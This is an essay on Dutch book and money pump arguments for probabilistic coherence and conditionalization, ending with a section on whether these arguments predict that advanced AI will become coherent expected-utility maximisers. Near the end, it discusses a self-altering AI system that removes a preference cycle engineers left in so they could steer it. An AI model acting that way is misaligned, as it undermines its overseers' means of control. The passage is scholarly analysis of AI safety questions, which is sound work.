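An agent that calculates this way would turn the bet down. It would pay at most 50 cents for either bet, or $1 for the pair, and the bookie would make nothing. If the agent instead multiplies the $1 prize by 0.6 and compares the result with the price, the same bet looks fair. Getting two answers about one purchase is the dependence on description that Ramsey called absurd. But an agent with this fault would still be safe from the bookie if it always calculated the first way. The inconsistency reading therefore fits the example better than a warning about losses does, although that reading still assumes that credences guide how the agent evaluates bets.

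### Reasons to leave incoherence alone

An incoherent agent may see no reason to change if it thinks that it will never meet a clever bookie, or that it would turn down a losing set of bets. Vineberg finds it hard to see why the mere possibility of a sure loss should then require coherence. Richard Pettigrew, in a book also called *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), likewise objected that an agent may think it will probably never face such bets.

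Hájek compares the warning about bookies to a warning about Venice. People can rule out dying a painful death in Venice by never going there, but that is hardly a reason to stay away. A sensible traveller considers how likely such a death is and how much they want to see the city. Similarly, a possible bookie should affect an agent's decisions only if the agent gives some credence to the bookie's existence, bad intentions and willingness to take either side of a bet. The laws of probability shouldn't require anyone to believe in such a bookie, least of all someone who rightly thinks there are none nearby.

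Gustafsson says that his principle avoids Pettigrew's objection because it makes the likelihood of exploitation irrelevant. He is right if the question is whether the preferences are coherent. Suppose a hotel's rules require guests to leave by the east stairs in a fire and require staff to lock those stairs in a fire. The rules conflict even if the hotel never burns. But how much trouble the owner should take to rewrite them does depend on the risk of fire. Similarly, how much effort an agent should put into becoming coherent depends on how likely it is to be exploited. As Hájek says, a Dutch book may at best show that an agent is irrational in one respect, and the agent may be doing as well as it can in every other.

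An actual exploiter wouldn't settle whether someone is irrational either. Hájek reports a 1991 example from Christensen in which the "Bayesian Thought Police" torture anyone who violates the probability axioms. It would be prudent to obey the axioms in that world, but the torture wouldn't show that the victims' beliefs were faulty as beliefs.

### The Czech book

Incoherence also makes guaranteed gains possible, through sets of bets that Hájek called Czech books. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 is as willing to sell each bet for 60 cents as to buy it. If someone buys both bets from the agent, the agent is certain to gain the amount it would have lost in the Dutch book.

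| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collects for both bets | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Agent pays out on the bet on rain | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Agent pays out on the bet on no rain | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Agent's net result | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |

The same reversal works for any Dutch book made from bets that the agent will both buy and sell at the same price. Coherent prices allow neither a sure loss nor a sure gain. So if the possibility of a sure loss showed that agents ought to obey the probability axioms, the possibility of a sure gain would seem to show that they ought to violate them.

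Hájek broke the tie by pointing out that the two arguments cancel out only if agents trade at exactly the prices they think fair, when an agent should also accept a price that is better than fair. Suppose the buyer who offers 60 cents for each bet approaches an agent with coherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. This agent thinks 60 cents is fair for the bet on rain and better than fair for the bet on no rain, so it sells both and also makes a sure 20 cents.

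Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, once they accept bets that are either fair or favourable, but they still can't suffer sure losses. The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain will pay at most 60 cents for the bet on rain and 40 cents for the bet on no rain, so it never pays more than $1 for the pair, which returns $1. Incoherence therefore exposes an agent to sure losses without allowing any kind of gain that a coherent agent can't make.

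This repair restores the argument that incoherence has a distinctive drawback, but it only compares what could happen and doesn't show how often an agent will meet either kind of bookie. Vineberg points out that someone who cares only about money and lives among Czech bookies could be rational to stay incoherent.

### Forced betting

In 1976, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter tried to answer the objection that an agent can refuse to bet. They imagined an agent who must announce betting odds and then accept bets at those odds, while an opponent chooses the size of each bet and which side the agent takes. Only money is at stake, and every dollar matters equally. They argued that incoherence would be irrational in this situation, and that the prohibition on incoherence could then be extended to all situations.

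Vineberg objects that the opponent might choose the sides that give the agent a sure gain, and an agent with reason to expect this could do well to announce incoherent odds. The opponent might also be unable to construct the Dutch book, for example if that required knowing a very complicated logical truth. But if the opponent is trying to win as much as possible and knows how, the agent should announce coherent odds, because otherwise the opponent can bankrupt it.

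But an agent can announce odds that differ from its credences. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 can announce 0.5 for each and so avoid a sure loss without changing its credences. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara made the general point in 1979 that incoherent degrees of belief need not be irrational, even where incoherent odds are. Someone who knows that a claim is either logically true or logically false, but not which, might do best to announce 0 or 1 even though the evidence supports a credence in between.

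A money pump doesn't need this kind of compulsion. Mr S. is free to refuse all three upfront offers but doesn't, because he expects to want the later ones. Gustafsson also applies his argument directly to the preferences that guide those choices, so Mr S. can't escape by misreporting his preferences. Gustafsson's step from a verdict about one situation to a verdict about all of them remains as controversial as Jackson and Pargetter's.

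### What follows if there is no rational luck

The idea that rationality shouldn't depend on luck supports only a weaker principle than Gustafsson's. If two professors have the same preferences and the same evidence about their department heads, it seems wrong to call only one professor irrational because her department head turns out to be a cynic. But we could avoid this result by judging both professors by what they had good reason to expect. A professor with excellent grounds for trusting the department head might then have cyclic preferences without being irrational. Gustafsson's principle goes further by making the agent's expectations irrelevant too.

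He could reply that luck also partly determines what evidence a person comes across. That won't persuade someone who thinks preferences are rational when they can be expected to serve the agent well, since what can be expected plainly depends on the agent's evidence. The disagreement is then about what rationality is, and inventing more money pumps won't resolve it.

A principle about every possible situation must also hold in very strange ones. Hájek retells a case from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and after that to eat as much apple as possible. Whatever she decides about the other pieces, she does better by taking any particular one, but if she takes them all, she has to leave.

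If this situation forces Eve to violate a requirement of rationality, then Gustafsson's principle implies that having her preferences is irrational, even for someone who will never meet Satan. That is hard to believe, since nothing seems wrong with what she wants. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude instead that a perfectly rational person can be open to an infinite Dutch book. Anyone who uses the principle to defend expected utility theory must therefore show that coherent preferences never force such a violation, so Gustafsson needs his reply to the infinite series of offers.

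Even if the principle is correct, it doesn't determine what an irrational agent will do. Mr S. has to give up at least one of his three preferences, but it could be any of them. He could stop preferring A to B, B to C or C to A, and each change would leave him with a different ranking of the jobs. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could move to 0.6 and 0.4, to 0.5 and 0.5, or to any other pair that adds up to 1. The principle also doesn't imply that either agent will change at all. Mr S. might choose between two jobs only once, and behave just like a colleague whose preferences are coherent.

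## Dutch books spread over time

The bookie who exploits credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain can place both bets at once. A bookie can also place some bets before the agent learns something and the rest afterwards. The philosopher David Lewis used such bets to argue for a rule about how credences should change. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973, crediting Lewis. It applies even to agents whose credences satisfy the probability axioms at every moment.

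### Lewis's argument for conditionalization

The rule is conditionalization. An agent's credence in H given E is its credence that both are true, divided by its credence in E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

An agent conditionalizes if, when it learns E and nothing else, it adopts this number as its new credence in H.

Let E be the claim that this evening's forecast will predict rain, and H the claim that it will rain tomorrow. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in H given E. But the agent tends to underreact to forecasts, so if this one predicts rain, its credence in H will be only 0.5. A bookie can then proceed as follows.

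1. Before the forecast, the bookie sells the agent a $1 bet on H for $0.60, and promises to refund the price if E is false.
2. At the same time, the bookie sells it a side bet for $0.05 that pays $0.10 if E is true.
3. If the forecast predicts rain, the bookie buys back the bet on H for $0.50.

Each price is fair by the agent's credences at the time.

| | E is false | E is true |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on H | $0.00 (refund) | −$0.10 (bought for $0.60, sold for $0.50) |
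| Side bet on E | −$0.05 | +$0.05 |
| Agent's net result | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

Tomorrow's weather makes no difference, because by then the agent no longer has a bet on it. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the general rule that the sure loss on a $1 bet equals the size of the agent's error multiplied by its credence in E. Here that is 0.10 × 0.5, or $0.05.

Skyrms had also proved the converse in 1987. Against an agent that conditionalizes, a bookie who bets on both days can achieve only what he could by betting on the first day alone. So if the agent's credences on the first day are coherent, no finite set of bets guarantees the agent a loss.

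### What the bookie must know

Before making the first offer, the bookie must know how the agent would respond to the forecast, but not whether the forecast will predict rain or whether it will rain. If the agent were going to overreact and move to 0.7, buying the bet back at the agent's new price would cost the bookie ten cents. To exploit that agent, the bookie should buy the bet on H first and sell it back later.

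A bookie who knows only the direction of the error can trade the bet on H without the side bet, which costs the agent money if E is true and nothing if E is false. Adding the side bet makes the agent lose in both cases. But if E is true, the side bet must pay the agent less than the agent loses on the bet on H, so the bookie also needs a rough idea of the size of the error.

For a loss to count against the agent, the bookie must not know in advance what evidence the agent will receive, but may know how the agent would respond to each possible piece of evidence. In an example from Mahtani, someone starts the morning with a credence of ½ that the cricket will be cancelled, and raises it to ¾ by lunchtime because storm clouds have gathered. A bookie who knew this in advance could buy a £1 bet on cancellation from them for 50p in the morning and sell it back for 75p at lunchtime. The person would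 be sure to lose 25p, despite having responded sensibly to the clouds.

An agent with no fixed rule can therefore avoid the Dutch book. Suppose a forecast of rain might move the agent's credence in H to either 0.5 or 0.7, and nobody can predict which. If the bookie has sold the agent the bet on H and its credence rises to 0.7, the bookie must either buy the bet back at a loss or leave the agent with a bet that might win. A bookie who starts by buying the bet faces the same problem if the agent's credence falls. Gallow notes in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that nobody can make this kind of Dutch book against an agent that picks its new credences at random. Skyrms likewise says that Lewis's proof "does not show that one must have an updating rule".

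Such an agent may still lose a lot of money, but nobody can guarantee that it will. Unpredictability prevents a guaranteed loss only if the error could go either way. If the agent will move from 0.6 to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.55, the bookie is sure to profit by selling it the bet for 60 cents and buying it back for 55 or less.

The bookie must also know what the agent might learn. Lewis assumed that exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence must be true. Gallow shows that without this assumption, agents that conditionalize are also open to Dutch books.

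For example, suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind door A, B or C. A host who knows where it is will tell the agent either that it isn't behind A or that it isn't behind B. Both statements are true if the prize is behind C. If the agent conditionalizes on whichever statement it hears, its credence in C will rise from ⅓ to ½. A bookie can therefore buy a $6 bet on C from the agent for $2 beforehand and sell it back for $3 afterwards.

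The agent could avoid this loss by conditionalizing on the fact that the host chose to make that statement. If the host picks at random when both statements are true, the agent's credence in C then stays at ⅓. Lewis thought that an ideally rational agent would always have this more complete evidence. But Gallow points out that some agents may have no credences about what they will learn. Whether they can be exploited depends partly on what they might have learned instead, and conditionalization, as philosophers usually understand it, does not take that into account.

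### Reflection

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen used the same method to defend a much less plausible rule, the Reflection principle. According to this principle, an agent's credence in H, given that its future credence in H will be r, should itself be r:

P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r.

Mahtani's example is Delia, who has a credence of 0.7 that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 0.2 chance that by 10pm she will be drunk and irrationally have a credence of 0.9. Her current credence conditional on this happening is still 0.7, so she violates Reflection.

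A bookie can sell Delia, for 4p, a bet that pays 20p if her credence that kebabs are healthy reaches 0.9. The bookie also buys from her, for 70p, a bet that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy, which is called off if her credence doesn't reach 0.9. If it does, she buys this second bet back at 10pm for 90p. She then gains 16p on the first bet and loses 20p by selling the second and buying it back. If her credence doesn't reach 0.9, she loses the 4p she paid for the first bet. Either way she is 4p worse off, although she seems right not to trust her drunken judgement.

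Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, described a stranger consequence of Reflection. Suppose you can bet on a coin toss, winning $1 if you are right and losing $2 if you are wrong. A free and harmless drug would make you certain of heads or certain of tails, but you can't predict which. If you satisfied Reflection, you would now believe that whichever outcome you became certain of would occur, so you would expect to win $1 by taking the drug. In fact, betting after taking the drug is no better than guessing, and your expected loss is 50 cents.

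If Lewis's method also supports Reflection, it may prove too much. Rescorla replies in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that the two arguments differ in what the bookie must know. Delia's bookie has to know at 10pm whether her credence has reached 0.9. If it has but the bookie thinks it hasn't, the bookie won't offer the last bet. Delia then ends up 86p ahead if kebabs turn out unhealthy, so her loss is not guaranteed. Giving the bookie only Delia's knowledge wouldn't help either, because people can be wrong about their own credences too.

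Lewis's bookie might also mishear the forecast. Rescorla shows that the bookie can still make the agent lose money if the agent makes the same mistake. Whatever forecast they think they heard, the bookie offers 50 cents for the bet on H, on condition that they cancel this trade as well if E is false. An agent that is certain E is false expects the trade to be cancelled, so it has no objection. If E is true, both trades stand, and the agent loses ten cents on H and gains five on the side bet, for a net loss of five cents. If E is false, both trades are cancelled, and the agent loses the five cents it paid for the side bet.

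No similar repair works for Reflection. Rescorla proves that in such situations, a coherent agent that conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss even if it violates Reflection. Rescorla leaves open whether Lewis's argument succeeds.

Mahtani also separates the two arguments by asking whether the bets would still lose money if the words in them meant something else. Delia's bets might not, because if "credence" had a different meaning, the bet that depends on her credence could be called off when the 10pm bet was not. But the bets against an agent that breaks conditionalization lose money whatever E and H mean. Rescorla objects that people bet on what a sentence actually means, so other possible meanings are irrelevant.

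Rachael Briggs proposed another test, under which bets reveal incoherence only if they would also lose money in situations where the agent had different credences. Mahtani's earlier paper, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, objects that some people who merely doubt their future judgement still count as incoherent under this test.

The bookie's fallibility can't fully explain what is wrong with the argument for Reflection, because Delia would be right to distrust her drunken self even if the bookie could read her mind.

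### Seeing the bets coming

An agent that knows how it will respond to the forecast and which offers are coming can work out that it will lose. Fahiem Bacchus, Henry Kyburg and Mariam Thalos argued in 1990 that ordinary deductive reasoning is enough to make an agent refuse such bets, whatever its credences. In Maher's more precise version of the objection, the agent predicts that it would sell the bet on H for 50 cents after a forecast of rain, so it declines to buy it for 60 cents.

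If the agent isn't sure that the bookie will make the later offer, it may reasonably take the early bets. It is then risking a loss for the chance of a gain, instead of accepting a sure loss. The bookie may be able to make it lose at will, but Maher doesn't think this shows irrationality. You aren't irrational to walk past your neighbour's house, even though your neighbour could shoot you.

Skyrms replied that the bookie can still offer another bet after the agent refuses both early ones. If the forecast then predicts rain, the bookie offers to buy a $1 bet on H from the agent for 50 cents, and the agent accepts. By the agent's present credences, that bet would be worth 60 cents if E were true, so it expects to lose ten cents with a probability of 0.5. Refusing the early bets therefore has an expected value of −$0.05, the same as accepting them. If the bookie adds a tenth of a cent to every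 deal, the agent does better by accepting the early bets, because it collects more of these bonuses. As in the Upfront Money Pump, looking ahead leads the agent to choose a sure loss.

The bookie has a good reason to come back. If the bookie began with the same credences as the agent and conditionalizes, they will value a bet on H at 60 cents after a forecast of rain, and will gladly buy one for 50 cents whether or not the agent took the earlier bets. But Skyrms's reply works only if the agent expects the bookie to return. An agent that knows no offer will come after the forecast can refuse the early bets and keep its money.

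Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, accepts Skyrms's reply but draws a weaker conclusion. The bookie succeeds only because the agent decides on each offer separately. An agent that could make one decision about all the offers and stick to it, as in resolute choice, would refuse the package. Rabinowicz therefore holds that an agent needs to conditionalize if it wants to decide on offers one at a time. Deciding this way is often worthwhile, because planning everything in advance takes effort and people can't always control what they will do later.

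Isaac Levi thought that only Dutch books whose bets are all placed at one time give a valid argument. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), he argues that the threat of becoming a money pump establishes neither conditionalization nor the ban on cyclic preferences. He also denied that conditionalization is the only legitimate way to change one's credences. Skyrms agrees about this, and claims only that conditionalization is the one rule that avoids a Dutch book in the situation Lewis described.

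### Whether earlier credences bind later ones

In 1991, David Christensen pointed out that a bookie can make a sure profit from two people who disagree. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in rain and her husband has a credence of 0.5. The bookie sells her a bet that pays $1 if it rains for 60 cents, and buys the same bet from him for 50 cents. Together the couple lose ten cents whether or not it rains, but neither has necessarily made a mistake. A sure loss from bets at two different times therefore doesn't by itself show that one person's earlier and later credences ought to cohere.

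Lewis treated one person differently because he thought that anyone open to a Dutch book, including one spread over time, has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. This is the inconsistency reading again. It fits the agent in the forecast example if the agent endorses its own way of responding to forecasts. The agent would then think that a bet on H is worth 60 cents given E, while approving of a rule under which it sells that bet for 50 cents in that case. But this reading doesn't fit an agent that merely predicts its future credences. Delia thinks she might be overconfident at 10pm, and she doesn't endorse the credence she would have then.

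Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, rejects the special treatment. When we judge rationality, he argues, the relation between a person's earlier and later selves is not importantly different from the relation between two people. Lenman, in *Reasons without Humans*, sets out the two parts of this view. Every requirement of rationality concerns a single time, and your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. So Delia should treat her 10pm opinion like that of a drunken friend. The view conflicts with both conditionalization and Reflection.

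Even if Hedden is right, an actual bookie could give people a practical reason to coordinate. A couple with a joint bank account should consult each other before betting if they know that someone is trading on their disagreements. A person shares a bank account with their future self, so they have a similar reason to coordinate their credences over time, but only if such a trader exists.

Conditionalization also seems too strict about memory. Mahtani imagines someone who is certain they are eating meatballs for dinner, but a year later has forgotten and has a credence of only 0.1 that they did. If nothing they have since learned bears on what they ate, conditionalization requires them to stay certain. Forgetting a dinner hardly seems incoherent, so Mahtani considers a weaker rule that applies only when the agent has lost no evidence. To exploit forgetful people, a bookie would need to know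 how their credences would change if they forgot things, and Mahtani leaves open whether a fair test should allow the bookie to know this.

Maher adds cases in which an agent should knowingly break the rule. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that Persi knows how a coin will land, but you know that you would become certain of whatever Persi told you. Conditionalizing would raise your credence only to 0.9. With the same stakes as before, listening to Persi and then betting has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. Without Persi's advice you wouldn't bet, so you should listen. Maher also shows, with a proof that doesn't involve a bookie, that when other things are equal, an agent can always maximise expected utility without violating conditionalization. Other things are not equal in this example, because you can't get Persi's information without becoming overconfident.

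Of these objections, only Maher's appeal to foresight depends on whether the bookie will be there, because Skyrms can answer it only by assuming a bookie who comes back. The agent without a rule, Rescorla's objection to the argument for Reflection, and Gallow's overlapping evidence concern what the bookie can know. Christensen, Levi and Hedden question whether the losses support any norm across time, and the forgotten dinner and Persi's advice count against conditionalization as a universal rule. Assuming a bookie who is always present and knows everything about the agent's credences wouldn't answer these last objections.

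## From exploitability to a forecast about AI

A money pump does not by itself change its victim's preferences. Mr S. could pay his department head every year until he retires and still have the same cyclic preferences. A writer who uses such examples to make a forecast about AI also has to claim that something will find and remove flaws like his.

### Omohundro and Yudkowsky

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, gave an early version of the forecast. Economists had usually started from axioms, but Omohundro, a computer scientist, thought it hard to argue that an AI system that had evolved in some complicated way would obey any particular set of them. He thought it more convincing to show that disobeying them leaves a system worse off. He defined a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources with no benefit from the system's own perspective, and argued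 that a system with no vulnerabilities must behave as an expected-utility maximiser. He expected all self-improving systems to end up behaving this way, however they began, because they try to get rid of their vulnerabilities. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) compares rational systems to "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

Omohundro is less definite about who causes the losses. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he says adversaries "have an incentive to find your irrationalities" and take your money. But he also describes an agent whose circular preferences about cities lead it to drive around, wasting its own time and energy. His definition covers both cases, because it counts a system as exploited if it "loses resources with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Elliott Thornley's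 *There are no coherence theorems* uses "exploited" more narrowly, for losses that are someone else's gain. *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability* (Smith 2008) summarises the mathematical appendix to Omohundro's 2007 paper, and in that summary an adversary or a bookie always collects the money.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives his version in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* (Arbital, 2015). An agent pays $50 each for taxis from Berkeley to San Francisco, from there to San Jose, and then back to Berkeley. It ends up where it started, $150 poorer, though the drivers were only selling rides. In another example, someone does set out to take the money, charging a person with Allais's preferences a cent to throw a switch and another cent to throw it back. In Yudkowsky's later Arbital essay, a customer pays a penny to go round a cycle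 of pizza toppings, and Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that the penny can stand for wasted time that nobody else gains.

Yudkowsky argues that if optimisation is strong and general enough, it will eliminate any behaviour that is clearly worse than an alternative that takes little computation to find. People should therefore be unable to predict any particular incoherence in a highly optimised AI system. This forecast is about how such a system will look to people, and it does not specify how the system works inside.

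Thornley's essay lays out this kind of argument in three steps. First, an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. Second, sufficiently advanced AI will not follow such strategies. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI will be representable as maximising expected utility. Money pumps are relevant only to the first step. As *AI prediction case study 5* points out in a critique of Omohundro, a theorem about which agents are exploitable doesn't directly imply that anything will drive an AI system to become an expected-utility maximiser.

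### What has to register the loss

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, says that coherence arguments can change an irrational agent only if they correspond to incentives for the agent, for whoever or whatever produces it, or for its competitors.

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI system to buy parts, and the system has cyclic preferences among contracts with three suppliers. A trader who knew this could offer the system one swap after another around the cycle and collect a fee for each.

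Training could remove the flaw if the training score fell whenever the system paid the fees. For that to happen, some training episodes would have to include a trader, real or simulated, who offers the swaps, and the score would have to count the money. A flaw that no episode triggers can't affect the score. Omohundro makes a similar point about evolution, which he thinks produces rationality "only in the situations that actually occur". He describes a bird that attacked its own reflection in the bumper of his family's car every day for a month. Its ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers, so natural selection had not removed the habit. Even without such episodes, training could fix the cycle by accident, for instance by teaching the system to add up the cost of a series of purchases.

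Developers don't have to wait for a loss, because they can imagine a trader or test the system with a simulated trader. But they will judge the loss by their own values. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose AI system then buys one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The system may be coherent, but its owner still has a reason to change it. So developers may make a system more coherent just by making its preferences more like their own, if their own are already more coherent.

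Market competition can remove the flaw only if the fees appear in the manufacturer's accounts and are large enough to matter beside everything else that affects its profits. Omohundro conceded in the 2008 talk that economics and evolution put pressure only on behaviour "which competitors are currently exploiting". Competition may also put pressure on behaviour that causes waste without an exploiter, but the loss must still actually occur.

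Omohundro thought that a system able to alter itself would be different, because it would examine its own structure and consider "all possible vulnerabilities", including those nobody was exploiting yet. The same would apply to a system designing its successor. In both cases the system itself would foresee the loss, so a merely possible exploiter might be enough to prompt a repair. But Omohundro added that the system would have an incentive to remove its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive", and whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how likely the loss is.

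### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written primarily by Grace, gives four conditions that an agent must roughly meet for the risk of loss to lead it to become more coherent on its own.

1. It can detect the flaw.
2. The realistic chance of loss is large enough for it to make the problem a priority.
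3. The possibility of loss motivates it to become coherent.
4. It is in a position to alter its own preferences.

The purchasing system might not meet all of these conditions. If it only compares two suppliers at a time, it may never detect the cycle. It may also have no reason to expect a trader, or no access to the parts of its program that produce its preferences.

Grace doubts that a loss must make an incoherent agent want to change, judging by its own preferences. Suppose an agent is willing to swap an apple for $1 or for $2, in either direction. Someone sells it an apple for $2 and buys the apple back for $1. The agent considered both trades even, but it is now a dollar poorer. It might decide that something is wrong with how it values apples, because it prefers $2 to $1. But it might equally reason that $2 is as good as an apple and an apple is as good as $1, so it has lost nothing.

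The agent can conclude that its valuation of apples is at fault only if it keeps its preference for more money and gives up another attitude. Yudkowsky assumes that his taxi passenger has a coherent preference for money, or for something money can buy, alongside incoherent preferences about cities. This assumption is reasonable for most agents that use money, but it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. Grace guesses that incoherent creatures often do want to reform in practice. A person who notices that they have paid $150 to end up where they started will usually be annoyed, and won't conclude that money is worthless.

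Even so, AI Impacts says that the pressure towards coherence might act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant". Grace notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not been enough to make humans coherent, and that people still insist on Allais's preferences. She also warns against inferring much about AI from this, because the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is to reform, and computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans a very long time.

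### Bales's case against the forecast

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales argued that the forecast fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least roughly comparable to humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. He divided the argument into three claims and rejected all of them: that there is a money pump against violations of each axiom, that AGI will avoid being exploitable, and that it is useful to know that AGI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser.

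The claim about the axioms fails for continuity. Gustafsson's argument for that axiom uses a weaker kind of exploitation, which Bales doubted AGI would need to avoid. An AGI that considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad might pay a fixed sum to remove any chance of it, however small. But a swindler who promised it infinite value for £100 would have to convince it that this was the best use of the money.

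The claim that AGI will avoid being exploitable has a stronger case. Developers will work hard to make AGI capable, they will keep and improve the most capable systems, and AI systems will help with the work. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, this effort should make it less exploitable. Bales agreed that it probably would, up to a point, but he thought the drawbacks of complete immunity would probably outweigh the benefits.

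Bales saw no benefit in immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation. If a preference cycle involves a rare mineral, only someone with access to that mineral can exploit it. Coherence also doesn't protect a system from most of what people ordinarily call exploitation. Employers exploit workers through economic power, fraudsters lie, investors profit from knowing more about the stock market than others do, and countries threaten each other with force. An exploiter who finds that an AGI has coherent preferences can try one of these methods instead. Bales did mention that an adversary who obtained an AGI's source code might find the AGI easier to exploit, but he didn't explore how much difference this would make.

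Bales also pointed out that some successful institutions have cyclic preferences. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows.

| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Democracies can behave similarly when one government replaces another. Smith had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same kind of voting cycle, arguing that a society whose votes can form cycles is "ridiculously exploitable", even by whoever sets the agenda within it, and that competition should eliminate such societies over time. Alice could profit from setting the agenda. If she puts X against Y and then the winner against Z, she gets Z. But she gains at her colleagues' expense, and the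 company may lose nothing. A board can also refuse to reopen a settled vote, which would stop an outsider from charging it a fee to go round the cycle. The survival of boards is therefore good evidence that groups with cyclic preferences can survive competition, but weaker evidence that they can do so while being money-pumped.

Making a system's preferences coherent, so that it is immune to money pumps, takes effort that developers could instead put into other work, such as teaching the system about financial markets, which might prevent larger losses. Perfect coherence also takes more computation than a bounded agent has available.

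A less obvious drawback is that the system must give up a preference. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor must lack at least one of these preferences, so suppose it prefers A to C. It will then pay to replace C with A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor is paying to make things worse. Bales noted that this assumes the original system cares about what happens regardless of which agent brings it about.

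### Weighing the loss against the repair

The trade-off can be written as an inequality. Repairing a flaw is worthwhile if

n × q × L > R + V,

where n is the number of choices the system will make, q is the chance that any one of them includes an offer that hits the flaw, L is the loss each time, R is the cost of the repair and V is the value of the preference given up. The exploiter enters the calculation through q.

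Suppose all copies of the purchasing system will make a million choices in total, and each trip round the cycle loses $20. The repair costs $500. The repaired system would also make five $20 payments that are pointless by the present system's preferences, so V is $100 and the right-hand side is $600.

| Who offers the swaps | Chance per choice (q) | Expected loss | Worth repairing for $600? |
|---|---|---|---|
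| Nobody | 0 | $0 | No |
| Ordinary suppliers, by coincidence | 1 in 10 million | $2 | No |
| A trader who has discovered the cycle | 1 in 1,000 | $20,000 | Yes |

The break-even chance is 600 ÷ (1,000,000 × 20), or 3 in 100,000. As with Hájek's bookies, a merely possible exploiter matters here only to the extent that someone expects to meet one.

More choices lower the break-even chance, which would fall to 3 in 10 million if the copies made a hundred million choices. This is a reason to expect more pressure on a widely used AI system than on Mr S., who may choose between professorships only a few times in his life. V also depends on who is deciding. Developers who attach no value to the system's cyclic preferences can set V at zero, so they have a reason to repair the flaw in some cases where the system itself doesn't.

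But the manufacturer could also wait, an option the inequality leaves out. If it noticed the trader after three losses, it would have lost $60 and could then pay for the same repair. The trader can take $20,000 only if nobody reacts to a thousand losses. Repairing a flaw before anyone exploits it therefore makes most sense when a single loss would be very large or when the losses would be hard to notice.

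### A more modest forecast

Yudkowsky can accept much of this. Arbital says that perfect coherence is too demanding for bounded agents, and predicts only that people won't be able to foresee any large and specific incoherence in an advanced agent. If a flaw is simple enough for a person to predict, the agent should be able to find it easily. If it is significant enough for people to care about, it should do enough damage to be worth removing. In the inequality, R is then small and L is large. If the purchasing system could fix its cycle for $1 without giving up anything it valued, even the $2 it expects to lose by coincidence would justify the repair.

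However, a flaw can be easy to detect and still do the agent no harm. Arbital allows that an agent might not bother to remove incoherences that do it no damage at all, but adds that nobody could exploit such incoherences to make the agent worse off. Bales's objection concerns flaws that someone could exploit but nobody does. Arbital's exception doesn't cover those flaws, yet the agent may have just as little reason to remove them. Being able to detect a flaw easily also doesn't make the agent any more willing to give up the preference involved.

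The modest forecast still matters for safety, because it implies that people shouldn't rely on an AI system being incoherent. Suppose engineers leave the cycle in the purchasing system so that they can steer it with well-chosen offers. The forecast then needs no outside adversary, because the engineers are exploiting the flaw themselves. The chance that an offer hits the flaw is no longer close to zero, so if the system can predict what the engineers will do and alter itself, it has a reason to remove the cycle.

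This reasoning doesn't apply equally to every violation of the axioms. An agent with preferential gaps that follows Thornley's policy is already safe from a sure loss, so the threat of a money pump gives it no reason to fill its gaps. Arbital itself says that it might be possible to build an incoherent agent if safety required one, but that this would probably be difficult because the design would have to withstand both the optimisation that produced the agent and any that the agent applied to itself.

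Bales reached a similarly weak forecast. He thought it plausible that development will push AGI towards behaving more like an expected-utility maximiser, especially in situations that it is likely to encounter and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

### Whether any behaviour could be incoherent

Bales's remaining objection is that the forecast may be empty even if true. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Bales gave the example of an agent that pays a penny to trade an apple for a banana, another to trade the banana for a carrot, and a third to trade the carrot for an apple. It might value bananas most at the first trade, carrots most at the second and apples most at the third. If so, it got what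 it wanted each time and nobody exploited it. Similarly, Grace observes that an airline doesn't money-pump someone by selling them a return trip to Paris.

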